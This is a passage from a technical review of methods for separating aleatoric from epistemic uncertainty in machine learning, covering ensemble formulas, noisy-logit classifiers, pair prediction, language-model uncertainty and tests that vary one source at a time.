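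Hofman and colleagues prefer a second version, in which the forecast is the prediction of one randomly chosen member instead of the ensemble average p̄. With the logarithmic penalty, this gives pairwise divergence. Their account weakens Schweighofer and colleagues' argument that mutual information mistakes the average for the truth, because the formula uses the average as the forecast and each member is treated in turn as the truth. Mutual information therefore suits a company that publishes the ensemble's average, while pairwise divergence suits one that publishes a single member's forecast. *On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty* (2024) sets out these variants together, including the divergence for a model that a developer has already chosen.

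A penalty can also be based on a decision, as in the zero–one rule, where the penalty is 1 if the category with the highest predicted probability is wrong and 0 otherwise. If two members assign lateness probabilities of 79% and 99%, both predict "late", so learning which is right would not change the prediction, and the epistemic uncertainty is zero. The table gives the epistemic uncertainty under each formula, using the random-member version of the zero–one rule. The columns have different scales, so values can be compared only within a column.

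| Members' probability of "late" | Mutual information | Variance, both labels | Pairwise divergence | Zero–one rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% and 60% | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.041 | 0.10 |
| 79% and 99% | 0.062 | 0.020 | 0.164 | 0 |
| 1% and 99% | 0.637 | 0.480 | 2.25 | 0.49 |
| All values equally plausible | 0.193 | 0.167 | 0.500 | 0.25 |

The order of the first two rows depends on the formula. A developer choosing which journeys to investigate would start with the second under mutual information and the first under the zero–one rule. *Uncertainty Quantification with Proper Scoring Rules* (2025) and *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) therefore recommend choosing a measure that suits the task.

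Changing the penalty doesn't remove the difficulty with additivity. When members predict 90% and 10% and the true chance is 50%, the Brier version reports 0.18 of noise instead of 0.5. Hofman and colleagues offer an alternative that doesn't average the predictions. It treats them as a set, called a credal set, and reports the lowest and highest entropy in the set as bounds on the noise. The epistemic number is the largest divergence between any two predictions in the set. For a learner that treats every probability as possible, the noise lies between 0 and 0.693 nats, and the learner has no basis for a narrower range. But a single outlying member can set either bound, and adding members to an ensemble can never narrow the range. For the members at 90% and 10%, both bounds are 0.325 nats, so the range misses the true noise of 0.693 nats.

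### How much the formula matters in use

The formulas often rank real images similarly. Sale and colleagues trained five-member ensembles on pictures of clothing or on CIFAR-10, then used epistemic uncertainty to pick out images from other datasets. The score was again the chance that an unfamiliar example outranks a familiar one. When ensembles trained on clothing had to pick out handwritten digits, mutual information scored 0.895 and label-wise variance 0.882. When those trained on CIFAR-10 had to pick out house numbers, the scores were 0.760 and 0.761.

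Schweighofer and colleagues found larger differences for some methods on ImageNet. Pairwise divergence raised the score for detecting unfamiliar images from 0.682 to 0.720 with Monte Carlo dropout, and from 0.561 to 0.605 with ensembles whose members differed only in the last layer. But with an ensemble of different pre-trained networks, the scores were almost equal (0.717 and 0.718), and on a set of photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong, pairwise divergence did slightly worse (0.880 against 0.890).

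The per-class measure had a clearer advantage where some errors were more serious than others. Toure and Stephens graded diabetic eye disease from photographs and passed the most uncertain cases to a doctor. They measured risk as the share of serious cases that the model kept and wrongly graded as safe, summarised over different numbers of referrals. Ranking cases by C for the serious grades reduced this risk by 34.7% compared with ranking them by mutual information. Some of that gain probably arises because the ranking by C uses information about which grades matter and mutual information doesn't. Across their experiments, the method for generating the varied predictions affected the uncertainty estimates at least as much as the formula did.

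## Label noise in classification and what a single label cannot reveal

The formulas for categories all start from the ensemble members' probabilities. A classifier computes these from its logits, one raw score f_c per category, with the softmax function:

p_c = exp(f_c) / Σ exp(f_j)

Unlike a regression network, a classifier doesn't need a separate variance output, because the NLL is lowest at the true class probabilities, which already describe the label noise. Kendall and Gal acknowledge that every classification task technically has input-dependent uncertainty.

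### Noise on the logits

Kendall and Gal added a noise output anyway. Their classifier predicts a mean f and a standard deviation σ for each logit. During training, the software draws T sets of noisy logits, averages the resulting probabilities and takes the logarithm of the average. If c is the recorded category and ε_t is standard Gaussian noise, the loss is

L = −log [average over t of softmax(f + σε_t)_c]

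The average has no exact formula, which is why the method samples. Sampling costs little, because the network itself runs only once per input.

Noise in the logits changes how much a surprising label affects training, which is the classification version of attenuation. It doesn't make new forecasts possible, since an ordinary softmax can already produce any set of probabilities strictly between 0 and 1. Suppose the logit for "late" exceeds the one for "on time" by 2 on average, and this difference has a standard deviation of 3. The averaged probability of "late" is then about 72%, which an ordinary classifier gives when the difference is 0.93. If the bus turns out to be on time, the gradient for the difference has size 0.72 in the ordinary classifier but only 0.34 in the one with noisy logits.

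Noisy logits improved segmentation slightly in Kendall and Gal's experiments. The score was the overlap between predicted and true regions as a percentage of their combined area. It rose from 67.1 to 67.4 on road scenes with 11 categories and from 36.5 to 37.1 on indoor scenes with 40 categories.

*Correlated Input-Dependent Label Noise in Large-Scale Image Classification* (Collier, Mustafa and colleagues, 2021) uses a model from economics to explain what an ordinary classifier assumes about label noise. In this model, each category has a fixed score plus a random term, and the category with the highest total becomes the label. If the random terms are independent and all follow the same standard Gumbel distribution (a skewed bell curve), the label probabilities are exactly those of the softmax. An ordinary classifier therefore already assumes that labels are noisy, and that the noise is equal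 in size for every category and unrelated between categories. This is unrealistic for a photograph of a dog, which people may assign to the wrong breed but are unlikely to label as an elephant.

Kendall and Gal's version lets the size of the noise vary between categories. Collier and colleagues also let the noise be correlated, using a covariance matrix that depends on the image:

Σ(x) = V(x)V(x)ᵀ + diag(d(x)²)

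For 1,000 categories, a full matrix has a million entries, but with 15 columns in V, the network outputs only 16,000 numbers. Before applying the softmax, the software divides the noisy logits by a constant called the temperature. A lower temperature better approximates the rule that the highest total wins, but makes the gradients more erratic.

A large network trained on ImageNet gave these results:

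| Noise model | Accuracy | NLL |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax | 76.7% | 1.08 |
| Independent Gaussian noise | 78.7% | 0.95 |
| Correlated Gaussian noise | 79.3% | 0.92 |

Most of the improvement came from letting the noise vary in size. The temperature also mattered. On two larger image datasets, independent noise with a temperature of 1, which is Kendall and Gal's original method, was no more precise than the ordinary softmax. Tuning the temperature raised its precision by about one percentage point on each.

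The strongest learned correlations linked categories that people easily confuse, such as partridge and ruffed grouse, or that often appear together, such as tennis ball and racket. Noisy logits combine well with ensembles. For a smaller network, accuracy rose from 76.1% with one ordinary classifier to 77.5% with an ensemble of four, and from 77.5% with one noisy-logit classifier to 79.5% with an ensemble of four.

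None of these scores shows that the noise estimates are right. ImageNet's training set has only one label per photograph, so it can't show how often a second person would have chosen a different label.

### Two groups behind one prediction

Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration*, illustrate the problem with a model that predicts from an X-ray whether a bone needs a cast. Suppose it predicts 50% for 1,000 scans, each labelled by one doctor. Perhaps all the scans are ambiguous, and any doctor would be equally likely to give either answer. Or perhaps 500 clearly show that a cast is needed and 500 that it isn't, but the model hasn't learned to tell them apart.

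| | All scans ambiguous | Half clearly yes, half clearly no |
|---|---|---|
| Model's prediction | 50% | 50% |
| Expected labels | 500 yes, 500 no | 500 yes, 500 no |
| Average loss | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Entropy of the prediction | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| True average noise | 0.693 | 0 |

The model is perfectly calibrated in both cases, because half of the scans with a 50% prediction are labeled "yes". The entropy of that prediction correctly measures label noise for the ambiguous scans, but none of it is label noise for the clear ones.

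The uncertainty about the clear scans is epistemic because the scans contain the information needed to classify them, and a better model could find it. The bus company lacked such information because, without a rain gauge, it could not tell wet mornings from dry ones.

An ensemble may not reveal the mistake. If every member fails to separate the same scans, they all predict 50%. Mutual information is then zero, and the entropy formula counts all the uncertainty as noise. Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, show this failure on an artificial curve with both slow and rapid variation. Even with a large training set, the members of their ensemble disagreed little in a region where the ensemble fitted the true probabilities badly.

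A more flexible model might separate the scans, and its lower loss would show that the original model had missed something. But even if no model tried so far does better, the remaining uncertainty may not be noise. Johnson and colleagues cite a proof that, without assumptions about the true probabilities, single labels generally cannot show how close a model's predictions are to those probabilities.

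The hidden error is called the grouping loss because it comes from giving one prediction to a group of inputs with different true probabilities. *Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification To Improve Decisions From Black-Box Models* estimates this loss for language models that answer questions with inherent noise. The loss was substantial, though smaller in larger models.

### Why a different loss does not help

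Some methods train a single network to estimate its own epistemic uncertainty. The best known, evidential deep learning, predicts a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over possible sets of class probabilities. A wide distribution is meant to indicate uncertainty about the probabilities themselves, and in a two-class problem, a narrow one centred on 50% is meant to indicate that both classes are equally likely.

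A network can't learn from single labels how wide its predicted distribution should be. The table compares three predicted distributions for the chance of a cast, all centred on 50%. Most of the middle one lies within seven percentage points of the centre.

| Predicted distribution | Loss of the average probability | Average of the losses | Chance that two doctors both say "cast" |
|---|---|---|---|
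| All values equally plausible | 0.693 | 1.000 | 0.333 |
| Narrow | 0.693 | 0.696 | 0.251 |
| Exactly 50% | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.250 |

If the loss uses the average probability, the width of the distribution does not affect it, so training gives no information about the width. If training averages the loss over the distribution, it always favours the narrowest distribution, even when the data are scarce. A developer can add a penalty that favours wide distributions, but the width then depends on the strength of the penalty. According to Johnson and colleagues, Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman proved in 2022 that many such losses do not reward accurate reports of uncertainty.

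The last column suggests a way out, because the distributions do differ in what they imply about a second label.

### Predicting pairs

Johnson and colleagues train a network on two independent answers for each input, so that it predicts the probability of every possible pair. The four combinations of "yes" and "no" are equally likely for the ambiguous scans, while two doctors always agree on the clear ones. Knowing the first answer therefore improves the prediction of the second only if the model has missed something about the scan. Johnson and colleagues compare a model that benefits from the first answer to a student who copies from a neighbour, which an expert has no need to do.

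The size of the improvement measures the epistemic uncertainty. If p(x) is the true probability of "yes" for scan x, two independent doctors both say "yes" with probability p(x)². Averaged over all scans with the same prediction p̄, this gives

variance of p(x) = P(yes, yes) − p̄² = p̄ · [P(second yes | first yes) − p̄]

For the ambiguous scans the result is 0.5 × (0.5 − 0.5) = 0. For the clear ones it is 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25, which is correct, since their true probabilities are all 0 or 1. The pairs also measure the noise, because the average of p(x)[1 − p(x)] is half the rate at which two doctors disagree.

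Johnson and colleagues prove that a model is calibrated on pairs exactly when its single-answer probabilities and these variances are both correct on average over the inputs it groups together. The proof makes no assumption about the true probabilities. It gives a confidence interval in which, for a variance V, the true probability lies within √(V/0.05) of the prediction for at least 95% of such inputs. Keeping this bound below ten percentage points requires V under 0.0005, so the interval is informative only when the model is already very accurate.

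The guarantee depends on the pair predictions being calibrated, which training doesn't ensure. For two categories, a developer can check with held-out pairs. With "yes" coded as 1 and "no" as 0, the product

(y₁ − p̂)(y₂ − p̂)

has an average equal to the squared error of the predicted probability p̂, because the two answers are independent. For the clear scans the product is always 0.25. For the ambiguous scans it is 0.25 or −0.25 equally often, so it averages zero. Johnson and colleagues use these products to correct the intervals of any model, calibrated or not.

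They tested pair prediction on CIFAR-10H, for which at least 50 people labelled each of the 10,000 test images in CIFAR-10. The people's votes stand in for the true probabilities, so the actual error of each prediction is known. All methods trained on two randomly chosen labels per image, and the other methods treated the two labels as separate examples. The harder version added categories and scrambled the middle of each image. The table shows each method's average epistemic variance next to its actual squared error, which should be equal:

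| Method | Estimate | Actual error | Estimate, harder version | Actual error, harder version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of eight | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| Evidential | 0.053 | 0.430 | 0.031 | 0.418 |
| Pairs | 0.052 | 0.068 | 0.134 | 0.154 |
| Pairs, modified network | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |

The ensemble's error nearly tripled on the harder version, but the disagreement among its members stayed the same. Pair prediction followed the change closely. With the ordinary network, pair prediction was less accurate than the ensemble (93.6% against 94.9%). It matched the ensemble with the modified network, whose output layer approximates a Gaussian process (a distribution over functions).

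### More labels, and what they cost

Two labels per input reveal the variance of the true probabilities within a group, but not their whole distribution. Ahdritz and colleagues extend the idea to k labels per input. Their model predicts a mixture of probability distributions, such as "half of these scans are certain to need a cast and half are certain not to". The model is higher-order calibrated if this mixture matches the actual mixture among all inputs that receive the same prediction.

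In that case, the entropy formula's noise estimate equals the true average noise in the group, and mutual information equals the average divergence of the true distributions from their mean. Like Johnson and colleagues' theorem, this holds for any data distribution, but it concerns group averages. For example, if a group contains equal numbers of ambiguous and clear scans, the correct average noise is 0.347 nats, but that figure is wrong for every individual scan.

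The number of labels needed per input depends on the measure of noise. With k labels per input, a developer can estimate the averages of p, p² and so on up to p^k. Two labels are therefore enough for variance, which is p(1 − p). Entropy needs more because it contains a logarithm, which a low-degree polynomial can only approximate.

A developer can apply the method to a trained classifier by grouping inputs with similar predictions and recording which combinations of labels occur in each group. Ahdritz and colleagues trained a network on single-label CIFAR-10 images, sorted its predictions into 100 groups, and used half of CIFAR-10H to learn the mixtures. On the other half, the noise estimates improved as the number of labels per image, k, increased, with a clear gain beyond two. In three of the groups with the highest entropy, the estimates were 0.46, 0.47 and 0.50, against true values of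 0.47, 0.47 and 0.51.

The theoretical guarantee needs much more data than this experiment suggests. Ahdritz and colleagues' theorem guarantees learning a group's mixture to within 0.1 with 95% confidence from about 1,000 inputs if there are two categories and two labels per input. For ten categories, the guarantee needs about 8,200 inputs with two labels each, or 12.8 million with ten labels each. These numbers are sufficient but not necessary, since the experiment worked with only 5,000 images for all 100 groups together.

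Sometimes extra labels are impossible to obtain. Ahdritz and colleagues note that each patient has only one health outcome, and the bus company can't rerun Tuesday's 8 a.m. journey under identical conditions. The labels also have to be independent. Two doctors who learned the same mistaken rule will agree, and the method will treat their shared mistake as the truth. The guarantees also don't cover out-of-distribution inputs, and Ahdritz and colleagues leave detecting them as an open question.

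### Language models and questions with several answers

Researchers usually test uncertainty estimates for language models on questions with one correct answer, which have no aleatoric uncertainty. *The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber et al., 2025) tests what happens when several answers are correct. It introduces two datasets, MAQA* (468 questions) and AmbigQA* (2,553 questions), and estimates the true distribution of answers from how often English Wikipedia mentions each fact. For "What is one essential component of the fire triangle?", the counts were 31 for heat, 32 for fuel and 25 for oxygen, so the estimated probabilities are 35%, 36% and 29%.

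They call this distribution p* and the model's distribution p, and define the epistemic error as the Kullback–Leibler divergence of p from p*. To estimate p, they sampled 30 answers from the model and grouped those with the same meaning. They then compared pairs of questions and measured how often an estimator gives the higher value to the question with the larger epistemic error. Random guessing scores 0.5. The table gives the range of scores across six models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 8 to 14 billion parameters. TriviaQA is a standard set of questions with single answers.

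| Estimator | TriviaQA | MAQA* | AmbigQA* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy (entropy over meanings) | 0.73–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Probability of the likeliest answer | 0.69–0.79 | 0.49–0.56 | 0.56–0.64 |
| Change after a suggested answer | 0.69–0.90 | 0.53–0.60 | 0.56–0.66 |
| Small network reading internal activations | 0.69–0.80 | 0.56–0.64 | 0.61–0.62 |
| Mutual information between three models | 0.85–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.58–0.60 |

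Tomov and colleagues describe the results on ambiguous questions as close to random. That is accurate for mutual information on MAQA*, but some scores on AmbigQA* are clearly better than guessing, probably in part because many AmbigQA* questions have almost no ambiguity. *MAQA*, the 2024 paper that supplied the questions for MAQA*, also found that scores fell more on its own multi-answer questions than on AmbigQA's.

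Tomov and colleagues explain the contrast mathematically. If only one answer is correct, the epistemic error is −log p(correct answer). A model that spreads its probability evenly over four answers gives the correct one at most 25%, so its error is at least 1.39 nats. High entropy therefore guarantees a large error, and low entropy usually means a small one if the model is accurate on average. If several answers are correct, the even spread may be exactly right. For any prediction p, the error is zero if the true distribution p* equals p, but another possible p* gives an error of at least log K, where K is the number of possible answers, and no formula that uses p alone can distinguish these cases.

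Their argument against mutual information is weaker. They imagine an ensemble in which each member is certain of a different answer, when in fact all the answers are equally likely. Mutual information is then at its maximum, although the averaged prediction has no error. But the members disagree completely about the true distribution and their average is right only by luck, so a high estimate of uncertainty can be reasonable even though the prediction is correct. The measured score of about 0.5 is harder to dismiss, although it comes from three different models rather than one model trained several times.

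The contrast was sharper in larger models. As the Gemma models grew from 1 to 27 billion parameters, semantic entropy's score rose from 0.78 to 0.93 on TriviaQA but fell from 0.69 to 0.52 on MAQA*. Tomov and colleagues suggest that a small model without the relevant knowledge produces arbitrary answers, so its entropy still indicates ignorance, while a larger model's entropy more often reflects real ambiguity.

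The definition of the true distribution is open to question. If a model answers "heat" 98% of the time and gives the other two answers 1% each, its epistemic error on the fire-triangle question is 1.9 nats, though it never answers wrongly. Tomov and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has shown that language models approach Wikipedia's frequencies as their training data grow. Counts from two other text collections gave similar scores, so counting errors are unlikely to explain the results, but this doesn't show that frequency of mention is the right standard.

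Grünefeld and colleagues used a more practical standard, whether the answer was correct, and found a different pattern. Their gradient-based estimates did best on TruthfulQA, scoring 0.63 on questions with competing plausible answers. On TriviaQA, the epistemic estimate performed close to chance.

Tomov and colleagues recommend building uncertainty into training, and mention pair prediction and evidential learning. A proof by Bengs and colleagues counts against evidential learning. Pair prediction has had one small success with language, in which Johnson and colleagues trained a 19-million-parameter model on pairs of true statements about the digits of π, such as "That's an even number". Many different statements are true of each digit, so a low probability doesn't by itself indicate ignorance. They therefore divided the probability of a statement by its probability when that statement was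 already the first answer.

Suppose one statement makes up 10% of the answers about a certain digit. A model that has learned the digit gives the statement 10% both times, a ratio of 1. A model that considers ten digits equally likely, only one of which fits the statement, gives it 1% at first and 10% afterwards, a ratio of 0.1. If the pair predictions are calibrated, the share of false statements is at most one minus the average ratio. This limit generally held in the experiment. Filtering by the ratio left no more false statements than filtering by probability or by agreement between samples, and often left fewer. A few ratios were far above 1, which is impossible for a calibrated model. This happened mostly when the sampled statement was garbled.

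## Tests that change one source and watch both estimates

Researchers can check a noise estimate directly if each input has two independent labels, but most datasets have only one label per input. Researchers can instead change one source of uncertainty, retrain the networks, and see which of the two estimates changes.

### Three interventions

A method that truly separated noise from ignorance would give roughly these results:

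| Intervention | Epistemic estimate | Aleatoric estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Train on a smaller part of the dataset | Rises | Stays the same |
| Add random errors to the outcomes, or shuffle some of the labels | Stays nearly the same | Rises |
| Test on inputs from another source, or on a category withheld from training | Rises | No particular change |

In the noise test, the experimenter also knows how much the aleatoric estimate should rise. If a faulty clock adds random errors with a variance of 9 to every recorded bus journey, the predicted noise variance should rise by 9 at every hour. For classification, suppose the experimenter shuffles half the labels in a dataset with ten equally common categories. An image whose label was certain now keeps it with a probability of 55% and gets each of the other nine with a probability of 5%, so the correct entropy is 1.68 nats.

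The epistemic estimate should rise a little too, because noisy records teach a network less. The average of n journey lengths has a variance of σ²/n, where σ² is the noise variance. If that variance is 2.25 at 4 a.m., where the company has three records, the clock errors raise the true uncertainty about the mean from 0.75 to 3.75. At 8 a.m., with 4,000 records, they raise it by only 0.002. Nodet and George (2026), in *Tracing sources of epistemic uncertainty in deep learning predictions*, give the general formula for linear regression with equal noise everywhere. Without regularisation it is

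variance of the prediction at x = σ² · xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x

where each row of X is one training input. The factor after σ² depends on how well the training inputs cover the region around x. Doubling the noise variance doubles the whole expression, so a correct epistemic estimate has to rise as well.

*A Bayesian Perspective on the Role of Epistemic Uncertainty for Delayed Generalization* (2026) reports a similar effect in networks that infer a task from examples in their input, without retraining. Corrupting the answers in those examples raised both estimates. Some of the rise in the epistemic estimate is probably correct, because corrupted examples provide less information about the task.

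The other two predictions are only approximate. A smaller dataset gives a network fewer weight updates per pass, so the network may underfit and its noise estimate may include its own errors. Adding passes to compensate may lead the network to memorise the examples and underestimate the noise. Unfamiliar inputs can be noisier than familiar ones. For example, blurred photographs are unfamiliar to a network trained on sharp ones, and people also find them harder to label.

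### Outdoor scenes, roads and rooms

Kendall and Gal varied the training set and the test images for their dropout networks. For depth, they trained on a quarter, half or all of the outdoor Make3D images. For segmentation, they did the same with road scenes. They then tested each network on similar images and some of them on the indoor scenes of NYUv2. The table gives averages over all pixels:

| Training images | Test images | Depth, aleatoric | Depth, epistemic | Segmentation, aleatoric | Segmentation, epistemic |
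|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter | Familiar | 0.506 | 7.73 | 0.106 | 1.96 |
| Half | Familiar | 0.521 | 4.38 | 0.156 | 1.66 |
| All | Familiar | 0.485 | 2.78 | 0.111 | 1.36 |
| Quarter | Indoor | 0.388 | 15.0 | 0.247 | 10.9 |
| All | Indoor | 0.461 | 4.87 | 0.264 | 11.8 |

(The depth figures are variances. For segmentation, the aleatoric figure is an entropy and the epistemic one is the variance of the logits, in thousandths.)

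The depth results match the predictions well. Quadrupling the number of training images cut the epistemic variance by 64% and the aleatoric variance by only 4%. Indoor scenes raised the epistemic variance and slightly lowered the aleatoric variance.

Aleatoric uncertainty rose on unfamiliar data in Kendall and Gal's segmentation results, which contradicts their conclusion that it does not. The network trained on all the road scenes had an aleatoric entropy of 0.264 on indoor scenes, 2.4 times its value on road scenes. Indoor scenes may be harder to label, but the network had seen no indoor labels from which to learn that. The epistemic estimate rose almost ninefold, so it was still the clearer sign that the data were unfamiliar.

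The absolute values of the estimates are harder to interpret than their changes. The depth network trained on all the data had an epistemic variance of 4.87 on rooms it had never seen, while the network trained on a quarter of the data had 7.73 on familiar scenes, so a threshold for "unfamiliar" chosen for one network would fail on the other. An aleatoric estimate can also stay steady and still be wrong. For the full outdoor dataset, the two variances add up to about 3.3, but the root-mean-square error of 3.87 corresponds to an average squared error of 15. If the units are the same throughout, the two estimates together account for only about a fifth of the error.

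Kendall and Gal also trained networks that modelled just one source of uncertainty. Whichever source a network modelled, its estimate ranked pixels by reliability in much the same way. Kendall and Gal suggest that an estimate of one source partly makes up for the absence of the other.

### Beyond the end of a curve

Valdenegro-Toro and Saromo Mori (2022), in *A Deeper Look into Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Disentanglement*, compared four ways of producing varied predictions. Besides five-member ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout, they used DropConnect, which switches off individual weights, and Flipout, which draws weights from learned bell curves. They trained the networks on 1,000 points from

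y = x sin(x) + ε₁x + ε₂

with x between 0 and 10. The errors ε₁ and ε₂ are Gaussian with equal variance, so the noise variance is proportional to x² + 1. It more than doubles between x = 10 and x = 15, where the networks had no training data.

Beyond x = 10, ensembles and Flipout predicted constant noise, while a single network with a variance output predicted noise that kept growing. Valdenegro-Toro and Saromo Mori conclude that aleatoric estimates are unreliable on unfamiliar inputs. That seems right, but the training data contain no evidence of whether the noise keeps growing past 10, so the single network was right by luck, and the constant prediction is not really a failure to separate the sources.

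The epistemic estimate should have been high outside the training range, but the ensemble's disagreement stayed low there when its members used the ordinary NLL. Disagreement increased when they used β-NLL with β = 0.5, so a loss designed to improve the fit of the mean and variance also changed the epistemic estimate. Dropout and DropConnect instead gave epistemic estimates that were too high inside the training range.

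The second test used FER+, a set of face photographs in which ten people labeled each face with one of eight emotions. Valdenegro-Toro and Saromo Mori examined the five test photographs on which people disagreed most. Flipout reported almost no epistemic uncertainty for any of them, even where its prediction was wrong. The researchers had expected every method to give the same aleatoric estimate, because noise is a property of the data, but the estimates varied. They rated ensembles best overall, though five photographs are weak evidence for a ranking. Faces that people disagree about may also be the hardest to learn, in which case aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty would actually rise together.

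### An error score for classifiers

de Jong, Sabatelli and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Uncertainty Disentanglement Error in Classification*, raise this last objection to the face experiment, although Valdenegro-Toro is one of them. Their remedy is to change one source at a time. Later versions of the paper define two requirements. Let U_a and U_e be the true aleatoric and epistemic uncertainties, and u_a the aleatoric estimate.

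- Consistency: u_a is positively correlated with U_a.
- Orthogonality: if U_a and U_e are uncorrelated, u_a is uncorrelated with U_e.

The epistemic estimate has to meet the same requirements with the roles swapped. Consistency alone is easy to satisfy. Suppose a method reports the sum U_a + U_e as both estimates. If the true uncertainties are independent and have equal variance, each estimate has a correlation of 0.71 with each source, so both are consistent and neither is orthogonal. On ordinary test data, even perfect estimates will be correlated if the true uncertainties are, so benchmarks that treat such correlations as a fault can penalize correct estimates.

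de Jong and colleagues used CIFAR-10, pictures of clothing, chemical measurements of wines, and recordings of brain activity. They trained on seven shares of each dataset, from 1% to 100%. In separate runs they shuffled between 0 and 100% of the labels, in both the training and the test data. Nobody can observe the true uncertainties, so they used the error rate as a stand-in for whichever source they were changing. Their disentanglement error is

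|r(aleatoric, size)| + |r(epistemic, size) − 1| + |r(aleatoric, noise) − 1| + |r(epistemic, noise)|

where r is the correlation between an estimate and the error rate across the runs of the size test or the noise test. The published scores match the average of the four terms, not their sum.

The next table shows the correlations for ensembles of ten, averaged over the four datasets. It compares the entropy formulas with Kendall and Gal's noisy logits. With noisy logits, the aleatoric estimate is the average predicted variance, and the epistemic estimate is the variance of the mean logits.

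| Test | Estimate | Ideal | Entropy formulas | Noisy logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less data | Epistemic | 1 | 0.96 | 0.34 |
| Less data | Aleatoric | 0 | −0.87 | −0.74 |
| More label noise | Aleatoric | 1 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| More label noise | Epistemic | 0 | 0.63 | 0.99 |

With the entropy formulas, each estimate follows its own source closely but also depends on the other source. With noisy logits, the epistemic estimate follows label noise more closely than it follows a lack of data.

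Ensembles with the entropy formulas had the best (lowest) average score, 0.41, followed by Flipout with 0.44 and the two dropout methods with 0.46. With noisy logits, the scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.73. Ensembles' lead over Flipout is within the margins of error, and the correlations that de Jong and colleagues list in detail reverse the order, with 0.39 for ensembles and 0.36 for Flipout. The advantage of the entropy formulas over noisy logits is better supported than any ranking of the methods that use the formulas.

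The aleatoric estimate of these ensembles fell on all four datasets as the training set shrank. The training schedule probably contributed. To avoid underfitting, de Jong and colleagues used proportionally more passes for smaller training sets, so a network trained on 1% of CIFAR-10 went through its 500 images 10,000 times. Networks that have memorised their examples tend to be overconfident about new ones, which lowers their average entropy.

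Other training-size tests give different results for the aleatoric estimate. *JUCAL* recalibrates both estimates on held-out data. With its larger ensembles, the epistemic estimate fell on all six datasets as the training data grew, but the aleatoric estimate usually did not fall systematically. In *Real-Time Structural Health Monitoring with Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025), both estimates fell as the data grew. The aleatoric estimate there probably included some of the network's own error, which more data reduced.

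A perfect method would score above zero on the disentanglement error, because the last term penalises any correlation between the epistemic estimate and label noise, and a correct estimate should rise when noise makes the task harder to learn. Correlation also ignores the size of a change. If the bus company kept adding clock errors, the correct epistemic variance at 8 a.m. would rise by only a few thousandths, but it would be perfectly correlated with the noise, so the last term would be at its maximum. An estimate that rises and then falls, however, can have a low correlation. When de Jong and colleagues shuffled all the labels, the epistemic estimate from the entropy formulas dropped because there was no longer any pattern for the networks to disagree about.

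Correlation can also hide errors in the aleatoric estimate. *DeepUQ* (2024), which tests deep ensembles and evidential networks on regression tasks, found that the predicted noise rose in proportion to the noise added. But most of the evidential networks overestimated the uncertainty when the noise was low and underestimated it when the noise was medium or high.

de Jong and colleagues also withheld each category from training in turn and scored how often its images got a higher uncertainty than familiar ones. On CIFAR-10, ensembles with the entropy formulas scored 0.701 with the epistemic estimate and 0.689 with the aleatoric one, which should have been near 0.5. Averaged over all four datasets, the scores were 0.741 and 0.743. de Jong and colleagues suggest that the networks map unfamiliar images to the same internal features as familiar ones, and they leave this test out of the error score.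 Another likely cause is that all members may respond to a strange image by spreading their probabilities more evenly.

The formula and the training method both affect the results. On ImageNet, with an ensemble of three, mutual information was much less correlated with label noise than pairwise divergence or the variance of the probabilities were. When Toure and Stephens trained the whole network from scratch, they found that the sum of their per-class measure responded less to label noise than mutual information did. When they started from a pretrained network, both measures separated the sources worse. They report that de Jong and colleagues found the same for pretrained ensembles.

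### El Niño in a changing climate

Climate change produces unfamiliar inputs that experimenters don't have to construct. *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* describes three ensembles of 100 networks, trained on simulated climates from 1850 to 1949, 1850 to 2024 and 1850 to 2098. Each network received three months of sea temperatures, ocean heat and winds, with the average warming trend removed. It gave probabilities for four phases of the cycle, from La Niña (cool) to El Niño (warm), in each of the next 24 months. The researchers tested the ensembles on separate simulations.

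For test inputs from 1850 to 1949, disagreement was lowest in the ensemble trained on the longest span and highest in the one trained on the shortest. The training-size test predicts this order, even though the extra years came from a different climate. Forecasts began to deteriorate for test inputs from the early to middle 21st century, and disagreement rose from about 2040. Both changes were larger in the two ensembles not trained on the later climate.

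The average entropy changed less predictably. Between the early period and the later one, it rose for forecasts up to about six months ahead but fell for those more than about ten months ahead. Averaged over all 24 months, it hardly changed. A forecaster who relied on entropy alone would have become slightly more confident in long-range forecasts even though they were getting worse.

Long-range forecasting may have become slightly easier in the simulated climate, since the ensemble trained up to 2098 apparently showed the same fall in entropy. The researchers argue that the true noise did not fall at long range, because otherwise the forecasts would have improved. This doesn't follow, since growing epistemic uncertainty could outweigh a small reduction in noise.

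The entropy formula may also explain part of the fall. Long-range forecasts already gave all four phases nearly equal probability, so total entropy had little room to rise, and growing disagreement would lower the members' average entropy. Consistent with this, the two estimates were positively correlated at short range and negatively correlated at long range.

Disagreement consistently indicated that the climate had changed, but not how large the errors would be. It rose by similar amounts whatever phase the forecast started from, while accuracy fell most for forecasts that started from La Niña.

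### A protocol for a new model

The full procedure of de Jong and colleagues retrains a model 54 times, which means 540 networks for an ensemble of ten. On CIFAR-10, they found that four levels per test gave scores within about 0.05 of those from ten levels. A practitioner with a five-member ensemble could run a smaller version:

1. Train on 25, 50, 75 and 100% of the data, with the same mix of categories each time. Allow enough passes for the smaller sets, and use one fixed held-out set to decide when to stop. If the error rate hardly changes, use smaller shares.
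2. On the full dataset, add three levels of noise to the outcomes, and calculate how far the aleatoric estimate should rise at each level.
3. Repeat the highest noise level on 25% of the data. Ignorance caused by noisy records shrinks as records accumulate, so the epistemic rise should be smaller on the full dataset. If it is just as large there, the estimate is probably picking up the noise itself.
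4. Withhold one category, or one range of inputs, and compare both estimates on withheld and familiar cases. The bus company could leave out all journeys between 1 and 5 a.m.

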